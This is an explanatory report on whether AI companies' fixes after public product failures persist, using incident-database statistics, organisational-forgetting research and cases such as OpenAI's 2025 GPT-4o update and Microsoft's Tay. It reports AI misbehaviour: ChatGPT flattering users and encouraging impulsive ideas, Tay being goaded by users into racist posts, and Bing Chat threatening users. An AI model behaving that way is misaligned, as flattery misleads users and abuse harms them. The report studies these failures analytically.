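# How AI Companies Change Their Practice After Product Failures, and Whether the Changes Last

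## What counts as a lasting change after an AI failure?

AI products fail in public often enough that several organisations keep databases of the failures. Most research on these failures examines how they happen and whom they hurt. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) observed in *What Comes After Harm?* that much less research examines what the companies did next. There is even less evidence on whether they were still doing it a year later.

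After a failure, a company may apologise and correct the offending answer, or it may change how it decides what to launch. OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, responded in both ways within a week. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their angry or impulsive ideas. Two days later its staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the behaviour quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, committed the company to holding back future launches over bad behaviour even when its measurements looked good. That commitment, if OpenAI kept it, would affect every later launch, while the edit affected only one model's replies.

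### Failures, developers and deployers

In this report, an AI failure is an event in which an AI product caused harm, or behaved in a way its maker had to disown, and the public learned of it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a summary of definitions, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and "AI hazard" for events that could have done so. A chatbot that praises a foolish plan may have no identifiable victim, so the OECD's definition of "incident" could exclude it even if the company withdrew the product in embarrassment. An injury that never became public is an incident under the OECD's definition but not an AI failure here, because without public attention we can't ask whether the company's response outlasted it.

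A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that puts the system in front of users. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, records the two separately. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of its entries. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is also a provider if it has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name.

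What a company can change depends on whether it provides the AI system or only deploys it. An airline that bought its customer-service chatbot can switch it off, but usually can't retrain the underlying model. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that providers can also alter a system without notifying the deployers who rely on it. A deployer's fix can therefore stop working even if the deployer changes nothing.

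### How developers train and release a chatbot

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, which gives it a general ability to continue a passage. Engineers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or existing models. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

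Those ratings come from several reward signals that OpenAI combines. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects the result as much as the choice of signals. In the April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

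Developers also repeat this process often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model in question, in about a year, and each combined many small adjustments. A correction trained into one version can weaken in a later one without anyone deciding to remove it.

Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run evaluations, which are repeatable tests that usually score the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. They also try the model by hand, which they call "vibe checks". For the most advanced models and for risky new features, people inside and outside the company also do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system to find dangerous behaviour. The company then runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups' ratings and usage. For big launches, OpenAI describes its safety testing in a public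 system card. It documented smaller updates less thoroughly, and conceded that its release notes for this one contained too little information.

The newsletter Interconnects said there were hundreds of signals to check before such a release, but most of them can't block it. At OpenAI in April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) were used more to track progress, and no test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the A/B test had gone well.

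### Five kinds of change

A post-incident change is anything a company does differently because of a failure. There are five main kinds.

- A patch corrects a particular behaviour in a product that stays in service. LinkedIn added more diverse names to the data behind its name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias.
- A limit or withdrawal removes a feature, restricts its use, or ends the product. Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people in February 2024.
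- A launch gate is a check that a product must pass before release and that can stop the release. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour would create one.
- A change of people or structure alters who does the work or who answers for it. The German magazine *Die Aktuelle* fired its editor-in-chief after publishing an AI-generated fake interview.
- A rule on disclosure commits the company to telling outsiders what it used to leave out. OpenAI said that it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

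*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) checked a list of remedies that MIT researchers had compiled from published frameworks against 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. The frameworks had no category for several responses that occur in practice, so the paper added restrictions on products, action by courts and regulators, financial measures, and denial.

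Some of those responses fall outside the five kinds. A refund compensates someone for the last failure, but neither a refund nor an apology necessarily affects the next one. Denial is a refusal to change. Fines and new laws are acts of government, so this report considers only what the company does in response to them.

An investigation alone doesn't count as a change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies revise their safety policies after a blameless postmortem, which looks for what failed without seeking to punish anyone, and that revision would count. Xiao and colleagues note that the design-software company Figma never fully disclosed the findings of its review of an AI feature that seemed to copy existing designs.

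The kinds of change also differ in how much effort they take to maintain. A withdrawn product stays withdrawn without further action, but someone has to apply a launch gate at every release, even when the release is already late and a competitor has just shipped first. Gates are therefore probably more fragile, though they can also catch faults in products the company develops later.

### Four stages of persistence

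Persistence means that a change is still in use, and still working, after attention has moved on. Four stages separate a promise from that result:

1. The company announced the change.
2. The company put it into use.
3. The change was still in use a year later.
4. The change was effective when the next test came.

Companies announce changes in the present tense, which makes it easy to overlook the gap between announcing a change and putting it into use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the flattery episode, listed steps such as refining its training techniques and building more guardrails. An outsider can't tell from this whether the work had started or what would count as finishing it. The later commitment to block launches is clearer, since an outsider can at least say what would count as breaking it.

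A one-year threshold is arbitrary but sensible. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, a company makes about five major releases in a year, so there are about five times when a hurried team might skip the new step. Changes that companies announced after October 2025 are less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether they will reach the third stage.

The "next test" in the fourth stage is the next occasion on which the same kind of failure could happen. It might be a new model with the same weakness, or a user who tries the same trick. A change can remain in use and still fail this test, for example if the company consistently runs its new evaluation but the evaluation misses the fault. The result is a recurrence, a later failure of the same kind in any of the company's products. The absence of a recurrence does not by itself show that the change worked, because the next test may not have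 happened yet.

A change ends when the company openly reverses it or lets it lapse without saying so, or when the product or the company itself ceases to exist. Only an open reversal reliably leaves a public trace. The end of a change isn't always a relapse. Google's pause on images of people was temporary, and the fair test of a temporary limit is whether something that worked had replaced it by the time the company lifted it. Xiao and colleagues point out that companies have no obligation to explain or sustain permanent withdrawals, and that similar functions may reappear in modified form. Microsoft permanently shut down its chatbot Tay after it posted offensive messages, but the shutdown did not settle what would happen with Microsoft's next chatbot.

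### Why outsiders mostly see announcements

Outsiders can see a company's announcements but not its release process, and even the announcements can lack detail. Richards and colleagues found only a handful of official, unprompted responses from the companies involved. In these, the companies said they intended to learn but did not say what they would do differently, so the responses barely reach the first stage.

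After that, public information becomes scarcer. Incident databases depend on news coverage, and journalists cover what is surprising. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for reports on an incident when new articles add nothing new or when they run out of time. This is reasonable, but it means that collection tends to stop long before a change has been in place for a year.

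Legally required reports give the public little information about particular AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, but not to the public. In the United States, publicly traded companies must disclose risks that matter to investors, but their filings hardly ever report a particular AI incident.

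Researchers on organisations use the word "decoupling" for the gap between stated policy and daily practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which drew on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies, applies the word both when formal structures differ from what people do and when they don't produce the outcomes they were meant to. For example, a company might announce a check and never use it, or use it without getting the intended result.

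Decoupling, in which a company's practice departs from its stated policy, doesn't require bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that it can also start with employees who face uncertainty, conflicting incentives, or a role that lacks a clear definition or enough resources. An executive may sincerely promise a new safety review and then assign it to someone who has no authority to delay anything.

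The opposite error is also possible. Xiao and colleagues warn that they could easily miss changes that companies made internally and never disclosed. Some firms have presumably learned more than they have disclosed, but we can't tell how many from public records.

### Did the failure cause the change?

A change that follows a failure may have other causes, such as plans the company already had. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to echo its user, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. None of that work had become part of the release process, but the failure may have led OpenAI to include it.

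An outside authority may also have forced the change. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Allmendinger and colleagues class this among the changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Forced changes count, but their persistence may show only that the company is obeying an order. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, so if Rite Aid avoids the technology during that period, we learn little about what the company learned.

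A change that follows a failure may also be a coincidence, because a whole industry can shift at once. Allmendinger and colleagues found that disclosure of many kinds of AI risk in US securities filings rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A company that had a failure in 2023 and named a new AI risk in its next filing would seem to have learned from the failure, but it may only have been doing what its competitors did. A before-and-after comparison of one company can't rule this out, so it is better to compare the company with similar ones that had no failure, where they exist.

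In a single case, the best clue that a failure caused a change is often how closely the change fits what went wrong. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because the A/B test looked good, then promised to let such doubts block a launch, and that close fit makes a causal link believable. In its first statement, the company also promised to "continue expanding" its evaluations, but the word "continue" implies that it was already doing so before the failure.

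## How often do companies change anything after an AI failure?

Companies publicly changed something after roughly a fifth of the 1,060 AI incidents in one count, and issued a statement after almost half. Xiao and colleagues report the figure for statements directly, but the figure for changes is an estimate from their counts and depends on how much their categories overlap.

### What companies did in 1,060 incidents

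The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run collection of AI incidents and controversies. Xiao and colleagues took all complete entries submitted before December 2024. From a sample of 200, they identified ten kinds of response, ranging from public outcry to new laws. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo to process the summary of every incident and the news articles linked to it. They had the model list who had done what, label whether the text mentioned each kind of response, and cite the evidence.

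Six of the ten kinds bear most directly on companies. "AI company" here means any company that developed, deployed or sold the system.

| Response | Incidents | Incidents in which an AI company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 489 |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 97 |
| Design change | 112 | 109 |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 29 |
| Compensation | 65 | 53 |
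| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 39 |

Companies issued statements about four and a half times as often as they changed a design, and nine times as often as they paid compensation. Some used their statements to defend themselves rather than apologize. When Tesla was sued over a crash, for example, it released the vehicle's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

The researchers checked the model's labels on 200 cases, 20 for each kind of response. The model correctly identified the action in 87% of them and who had taken it in 79%. For design changes, it was right in 16 of 20 cases, and errors at that rate matter a lot when the action is rare. The model found design changes in 112 incidents and none in about 950. If it wrongly reported a design change in just 5% of the incidents that had none, nearly 50 of the 112 would be false. It may also have missed real design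 changes, and the published accuracy figures don't separate false reports from missed ones.

### Does the 28% for "reform" hold up?

Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents showed "reform", meaning structural change intended to prevent future harm. This figure must include removals, because the other three kinds of reform, which are design changes (112), discontinuations (47) and changes of law or policy (79), together cover at most 238 incidents, or 22.5%. But the paper classifies removals inconsistently, listing them under reform in its table of categories and under remedy in its text, alongside fines and compensation.

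The paper's discussion section instead gives 22% for actions aimed at structural factors. This is almost exactly the sum without removals, but the paper's next sentence lists product recalls among those actions.

It matters whether removals count as changes. Xiao and colleagues call them reactive and limited, and warn that similar harms may recur because the underlying design flaws remain. The category also includes very different actions. Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles changed the product by removing a driving mode called "Assertive", whereas a company that takes down one offensive image hasn't changed the system that produced it.

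The 28% also includes government actions. Regulators and governments took part in 54 of the 79 changes to law or policy, including South Korea's ban on possessing sexually exploitative deepfakes, while companies took part in only 29.

Counting only companies, the removals, design changes, discontinuations and policy changes add up to 274. If no company took two of these actions after the same failure, companies changed something in 26% of incidents. If the categories overlapped completely, the figure could be as low as 10%. The paper's own reform figure corresponds to about 297 incidents, while its four kinds of action add up to 359, so some of them overlapped. With the same degree of overlap, companies would have changed something in about 21% of incidents. Without removals, the figure is at most 17%.

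Some of the remaining incidents gave companies little to change. In one, police arrested a Massachusetts man for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images. Companies also had only weeks to respond to failures from late 2024 before the data ended. Both problems make companies look somewhat less responsive than they were.

### Counting articles instead of incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues got a much higher number. They used a later OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to extract "mitigation actions" from their 9,705 news articles, and obtained some from 6,893 of them, or 71%. This does not mean that 71% of AI failures lead to a fix.

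They count apologies, lawsuits, regulators' orders and even a company's denial of wrongdoing as "mitigation". By that loose standard, the rate in the AIAAIC data would also exceed half, since those responsible made a statement in 51% of incidents. The threshold makes a large difference even within one dataset. When Xiao and colleagues first read their incidents by hand, they found 671 (63%) with some tangible outcome beyond words, but they included consequential investigations and actions by anyone, not just the company.

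Counting articles also gives more weight to famous failures. Suppose ten products fail and only one company responds. If that failure attracts 20 articles that all mention the response, and the other nine attract one article each, then 10% of the incidents had a response but 69% of the articles mention one. The articles also came from three overlapping databases, so the same incident can enter more than once. Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared incidents with companies' securities filings, had to merge duplicates across the same three databases.

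A mitigation counted in the paper may amount to little. For example, GPT-5-mini extracted nine mitigations from a Daily Mail article headlined "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos", even though the article reported that the problem had persisted. The nine include an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and an assurance that thousands of people would work around the clock to flag content.

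### Official responses are much rarer

The AI Incident Database yields the lowest figure. Since early 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response, which they define as a public, official statement from someone allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the AI. Richards and colleagues studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They found 163 tagged reports from 48 incidents (5% of the total). They read these reports and found that only five met the editors' definition.

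Many of the other reports described people who were not responsible for the system. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, 21 tagged reports covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and legislators. Some reports quoted companies that had spoken only because a journalist or regulator asked. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher replied that a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

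Replies like these probably explain much of the gap between the five official responses in one database and the 489 company statements in the other. The first database's editors were looking for companies that came forward on their own initiative, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's count included any public statement, even a defensive one.

Richards and colleagues also compared the failures that drew tagged responses with those that didn't. Cases in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses, so clear responsibility evidently doesn't guarantee a response. The victim's status may matter too, though with only 48 incidents and such unreliable tags, the evidence is tentative. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay turned abusive towards the public, but when another organisation was harmed, it began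 a formal inquiry within a month.

### Errors in both directions

The response to an AI failure can be counted only once the failure is in an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps needed to get it there. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant.

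One of their examples of an incident likely to enter a database is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and whose maker issues a public statement. If a public statement makes an incident more likely to be recorded, the databases overrepresent failures that drew a response. They also lean heavily towards the United States. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) attributes 46.9% of AIAAIC incidents to that country.

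The undisclosed changes that Xiao and colleagues warned about create the opposite error. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86. These developers described monitoring their systems, adding technical safeguards and consulting experts, though unevenly. News reports seldom cover such work, so a company may have repaired its product thoroughly after a public failure and still appear in the data as having done nothing.

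Other companies appear to have done more than they did, because the language models worked from articles that often repeat a company's own account. If a spokesperson tells a reporter that engineers have added safeguards, the coding can't establish whether the safeguards exist. Xiao and colleagues note that companies typically make design changes at their own discretion and without external oversight, so there is rarely anyone to correct the record. Accounts of the same case can also differ. Xiao and colleagues cite Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot, while Popchanovska and colleagues report that the airline suspended it.

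It is hard to tell which error is larger, and the answer may depend on the kind of change. The data probably miss many product patches, because companies can make them quietly and have little reason to draw attention to the fault again. But when a company promises a new review process, it gets credit immediately, and outsiders can't easily check whether it followed through.

### No record of whether a change lasted

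None of the three studies recorded whether a change was still in use a year later. Xiao and colleagues coded each kind of response as present or absent, and Popchanovska and colleagues gave each text up to five labels. Neither method included checking the company again later.

The gap is hard to fill because of how the databases collect reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit an incident because they happened to read about it. The OECD's monitor groups related articles within a rolling four-day window, so if a journalist checked a year later whether a fix had held, the monitor could easily list the story as a new incident instead of adding it to the old one.

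Recurrences can also go unreported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A second failure of the same kind is usually less newsworthy than the first, so a company whose fix has stopped working can look just like one whose fix still works.

Xiao and colleagues' totals don't link incidents involving the same company. Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, appears in two of the incidents they describe. After a defamatory incident, it limited content creation to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race. After accusations that its technology was being used to misrepresent or exploit actors, it revised its content development process. The study counts these as separate responses, so it doesn't show whether one of the failures got past controls the company adopted after the other.

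## How long do lessons from failure last in other industries?

Researchers studying industries older than AI have measured knowledge depreciation, the rate at which what an organisation has learned stops affecting what it does. Their estimates range from no loss at all to the loss of almost everything within a year.

### A formula for forgetting

This research grew out of the study of factories. As a factory builds more aeroplanes, the labour that goes into each one falls at a predictable rate, a finding that *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of Olympic projects, credits to a paper by Wright. A simple learning curve of this kind assumes that experience only accumulates. The standard model of forgetting drops that assumption:

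K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge in month t. The retained fraction λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of last month's knowledge that survives. q(t) is what the organisation newly learns, which factory studies usually measure by that month's output. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. If new learning stops, the share left after n months is λⁿ.

If an organisation keeps learning at a steady rate, its stock of experience settles at q ÷ (1 − λ), where q is the experience gained each month and λ is the share retained from one month to the next. At that level, each month's gain equals each month's loss. The stock is four months' worth of experience if λ is 0.75 and 20 months' worth if it is 0.95.

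Researchers cannot observe the stock of knowledge directly, so they estimate the fraction retained by finding the value that best fits performance data, such as hours of labour per ship. Anything else that worsens performance after a slow period can therefore look like forgetting.

### Why two estimates for the same shipyards differ

The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that the shipyards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to kingcnut's blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which takes the figure from a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. At the higher rate (λ = 0.75), a yard that stopped building would keep 42% of its knowledge after three months, 18% after six and about 3% after a year.

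Thompson (2007) re-examined the case in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, using data from primary sources in the US National Archives. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate may well be zero. kingcnut gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month. At 5% a month, a yard would keep about 54% of its knowledge after a year.

Thompson's records let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more hours per ship, which would look like lost skill in a model that treats all ships as alike. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a similar doubt about aeroplanes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, asked whether workers really forget when production slows or whether other disruptions raise the cost. The apparent forgetting shrank once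 they accounted for shortages of labour and parts.

A second failure at an AI company can be misleading in the same way, because the company may have kept its old fix in full and run into a new problem that looks similar from outside.

### Do lessons from failure last longer?

Shipyards show how quickly people lose skill at work they used to do every day. Lessons from a disaster are different because an organisation may go years without needing them.

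*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined how well organisations that launch rockets into orbit retain lessons from success and from failure. It covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Madsen and Desai modelled the chance that a launch would fail given the organisation's earlier successes and failures, with a parameter for how quickly the effects of that experience faded. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure, against 34% of what they learned from a success, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business.

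If those rates stayed constant, half of a lesson from success would be gone in about eight months, and half of a lesson from failure in almost six years. The proposed explanation is that people have little reason to write anything down after a success, whereas a failure makes them document the cause, assign responsibility and correct the error, which puts the lesson into a form others can use.

The method has a serious problem, however. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested it on simulated data in which no learning could have taken place. They generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, and in their main example six attempts failed. They then predicted each outcome from the running totals of earlier successes and failures, as Madsen and Desai and several other studies had done. Each earlier failure appeared to cut the chance of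 another by about three percentage points. This result was statistically significant but impossible, since the chance of failure was never more than 1%.

The error comes from how the totals build up. The attempts after the second failure form a group that ends with the third failure, so every attempt in the group succeeds except the last. In any such group, failure always comes after the most successes, so success appears to make failure more likely. But the true failure rate is constant, so the calculation offsets this false effect with an opposite one, and earlier failures appear to make later ones less likely.

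Running totals also cause the usual test of statistical significance to give too many false positives. The test should give one on about 5% of random datasets, but in Bennett and Snyder's simulations it did so nearly half the time.

Bennett and Snyder proposed looking at the next few attempts after each outcome instead of running totals. Applying this to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failed operation predicted another. They did not redo the rocket study, and they noted that further controls can weaken or remove the problem. The direction of the difference between 89% and 34% may well be right, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

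### Voluntary recalls, drug errors and mine disasters

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compares carmakers' voluntary recalls in the United States between 1966 and 1999 with those the government ordered. Voluntary recalls led to a larger drop in later mandated recalls. The paper attributes at least part of the difference to shallower learning by companies acting under orders.

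Companies that recall cars voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with, so a voluntary recall may reflect good habits as much as cause them. The result is still relevant to AI companies because many of their changes are voluntary. It suggests that a company forced to change may fix the fault the regulator named but not related ones.

A lesson can also spread to companies that had no accident. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) found that American coal mining companies learned from other companies' disasters, as well as their own, how to prevent them. Mining companies have similar tunnels, gases and machines, which presumably makes it easy to learn from another company's explosion.

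In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) described a cycle in pharmaceutical companies, which have to develop new drugs while keeping patients safe. A serious error shifts a company's attention towards safety, but over time its attention returns to innovation, which makes another serious error more likely.

With the formula's fixed λ, a lesson fades at the same rate every month, whatever else the company is doing. In the drug companies' cycle, however, a long period without serious errors contributes to the forgetting. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) lists such periods among the causes, along with staff turnover, reorganisation, tension with investors and new executives. Pressure from news media, lobby groups and government agencies counteracts the forgetting,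 most strongly just after a disaster.

### How organisations lose a lesson

Staff turnover is the simplest way for a company to lose the lessons of a failure. People who lived through the failure know which warnings their colleagues ignored and why the obvious fix didn't work, and much of this is never written down. Handovers between teams have a similar effect, even when nobody leaves the company. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* describes how information about past decisions disappears when the team that developed a project passes it to the team that will carry it out.

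Retaining staff only partly prevents forgetting. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used records of ambulance companies and their workers to separate the effect of turnover from the decay of individual skills, and found that skill decay contributed substantially to forgetting. A paramedic who rarely performs a procedure gets worse at it even while staying in the same job.

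An organisation can also keep a rule and forget the reason for it. Easterby-Smith and Lyles list the reasons for setting up systems and routines among the things organisations forget. A slow check that hasn't caught anything in two years looks like waste to someone who never saw the failure. The check may have caught nothing because it deters the mistake, but nobody still there can make that case.

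If a company takes a risk ten times and nothing happens, its managers may decide that the risk is small, although ten safe outcomes are quite likely even when the chance of disaster is one in 20 each time. Production pressure then gives them a reason to act on that belief, because they can see the time and money a safety check takes on every release but not the accidents it prevents.

How fast an organisation loses what it has learned depends partly on where it keeps the knowledge. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) analysed 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 of a carmaker's suppliers. Each year, the suppliers lost 13% of the quality gains from deliberate improvement projects and more than 16% of the gains from ordinary experience. They lost less when the knowledge was in technology than when it was in routines or in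 people's heads. Gains from changes to the production process faded, but gains from quality assurance did not.

Put on the same scale, the estimates look like this:

| What the organisation had learned | Share left after a year |
|---|---|
| Building Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 3% to 14% |
| Building Liberty ships, 2007 estimate | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| Launching rockets, from successes | 34% |
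| Launching rockets, from failures | 89% |
| Car suppliers' quality, from ordinary experience | Under 84% |
| Car suppliers' quality, from deliberate projects | 87% |

The shipyard figures are monthly rates carried forward for 12 months, assuming no new learning. The figures in the two lowest rows of the table are fairly close to the one for rocket failures, and all three concern lessons that organisations had some reason to retain. But they come from very different measures of performance, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

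### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, 17 years apart. On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers had taken this as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

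NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The redesign lasted, as no shuttle was lost to a booster seal again. The safety office had the harder task of catching dangers that nobody had yet identified.

On 1 February 2003, Columbia disintegrated as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank at launch and made a hole in the wing's heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report found that the shuttle's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the orbiter. Foam repeatedly came off anyway, and managers gradually came to see it as a maintenance problem.

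NASA had a clear warning a few months before the Columbia disaster, when the shuttle Atlantis also lost foam during its launch. Atlantis returned safely, so NASA counted the mission as a success. strategy+business contrasts NASA's minimal investigation of that event with the response to Columbia, in which investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. This contrast fits Madsen and Desai's finding that organisations learn little from near misses.

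The Board also described pressure on managers to complete a stage of the International Space Station by a fixed date in February 2004, after a decade of cuts to the shuttle's budget and workforce. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who wanted photographs of the damaged wing had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind Challenger.

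Some of this was probably forgetting and some was a change that never fully took hold. The two are hard to tell apart, even with a long official investigation. As a rough comparison, an organisation that kept 89% of a lesson each year would have about 14% of it left after 17 years, so even the optimistic estimate from the rocket study allows for a second disaster on this timescale. But a smooth curve doesn't show that the new joint was part of the hardware of every later flight, whereas the safety office had to persuade people each time.

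### What this predicts for AI companies

If AI companies forget in the way these industries did, their records should show several patterns:

- Changes after a serious public failure should outlast changes after a near miss. If companies drop both at the same rate, the rocket study is a poor guide.
- Changes built into software, such as an automatic test that blocks a release, should last longer than changes that depend on someone remembering to raise a concern.
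- Changes should lapse around particular events, such as a reorganisation, a new chief executive or the departure of those who designed the fix. Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost many staff after a crash in 2023, is one place to look.
- Recurrences should follow quiet periods in which a company was launching products quickly.
- A company acting under an order should correct the named fault but show less improvement in related products than one that acted voluntarily.
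- One company's failure should lead its competitors to change too, at least where their products work in similar ways.

The last two predictions are especially hard to test, because companies choose whether to act before a regulator does, and competitors that change at the same time may be responding to something else.

### Does the comparison fit AI?

AI products change much faster than shuttles or coal mines. If a team has a 95% chance of keeping a new check at each release, it has a 77% chance of keeping the check through a year at GPT-4o's pace of five major updates, but only about a 7% chance through a year of weekly releases. Releases may therefore be a better unit than months for measuring how long an AI company retains a lesson.

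Frequent releases can also help, however. In the formula, regular practice replaces knowledge the organisation loses, and a team that runs a check every few weeks gets far more practice than one that prepares for a launch twice a year. Speed is a greater threat to lessons that are rarely needed, such as what to do when expert testers object to a launch despite favourable metrics.

A second objection is that many AI harms are diffuse. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes rocket launches as a field where failures are prominent and hard to conceal. A chatbot that flatters its users has no such moment of failure. It may slightly mislead millions of people while its ratings go up, and its developer could record the release as a success. The harm might then never prompt an investigation, and, if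 Madsen and Desai are right, the developer's lessons from the release would fade as lessons from success do.

This objection applies least to failures the public has already noticed. It still affects what companies learn from them, because a company with no clear measure of the harm can't easily tell whether its fix worked. Employees' incentives also affect whether they report problems, so the databases and the company may both be missing the smaller failures.

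AI companies might retain lessons longer because they can store them in tests, which are easier to keep than a shipyard welder's skill. Once engineers have written a test for flattery, a computer can run it on every new model, even if everyone who remembers the original failure has left. The car suppliers offer some support for this, because their knowledge lasted longer when it was stored in technology and their gains from quality assurance didn't fade.

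But a test keeps only the part of the lesson that its designers specified. As kingcnut points out, technology can't respond to new problems without people who know how to adapt it. A set of prompts that exposed flattery in one model may miss it in the next, particularly if developers have trained the newer model to do well on similar prompts. Someone also has to decide what score is bad enough to stop a launch, and whether to hold to that limit when the product is late. NASA, for example, kept launching shuttles despite having a written requirement about foam throughout the programme.

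## What did Microsoft keep from Tay when it launched Bing Chat?

Microsoft has twice had to disown a chatbot's behaviour within days of launching it. It withdrew Tay in March 2016, about 16 hours after release. In February 2023 it opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users, and the chatbot was soon threatening some of them and telling another that it loved him. The Bing search unit had a part in both products, so the lessons of Tay should have been easy to pass on within the company.

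### What Microsoft promised after Tay

*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit unveiled Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay talked with people on Twitter and adapted to what they wrote. Some users tried to teach it abuse, partly by asking it to repeat their words, and it was soon using racist slurs and calling feminism a "cancer".

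Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised. He blamed a coordinated attack and admitted that the company had prepared for other kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. A withdrawal should be the easiest kind of change to maintain, but this one failed within a week. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, five days after the apology. Tay posted about drugs before the company took it down for good.

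Lee's promise was about hostile users. It did not cover a chatbot that might behave badly towards someone who meant no harm.

### From a list of blocked topics to a rulebook

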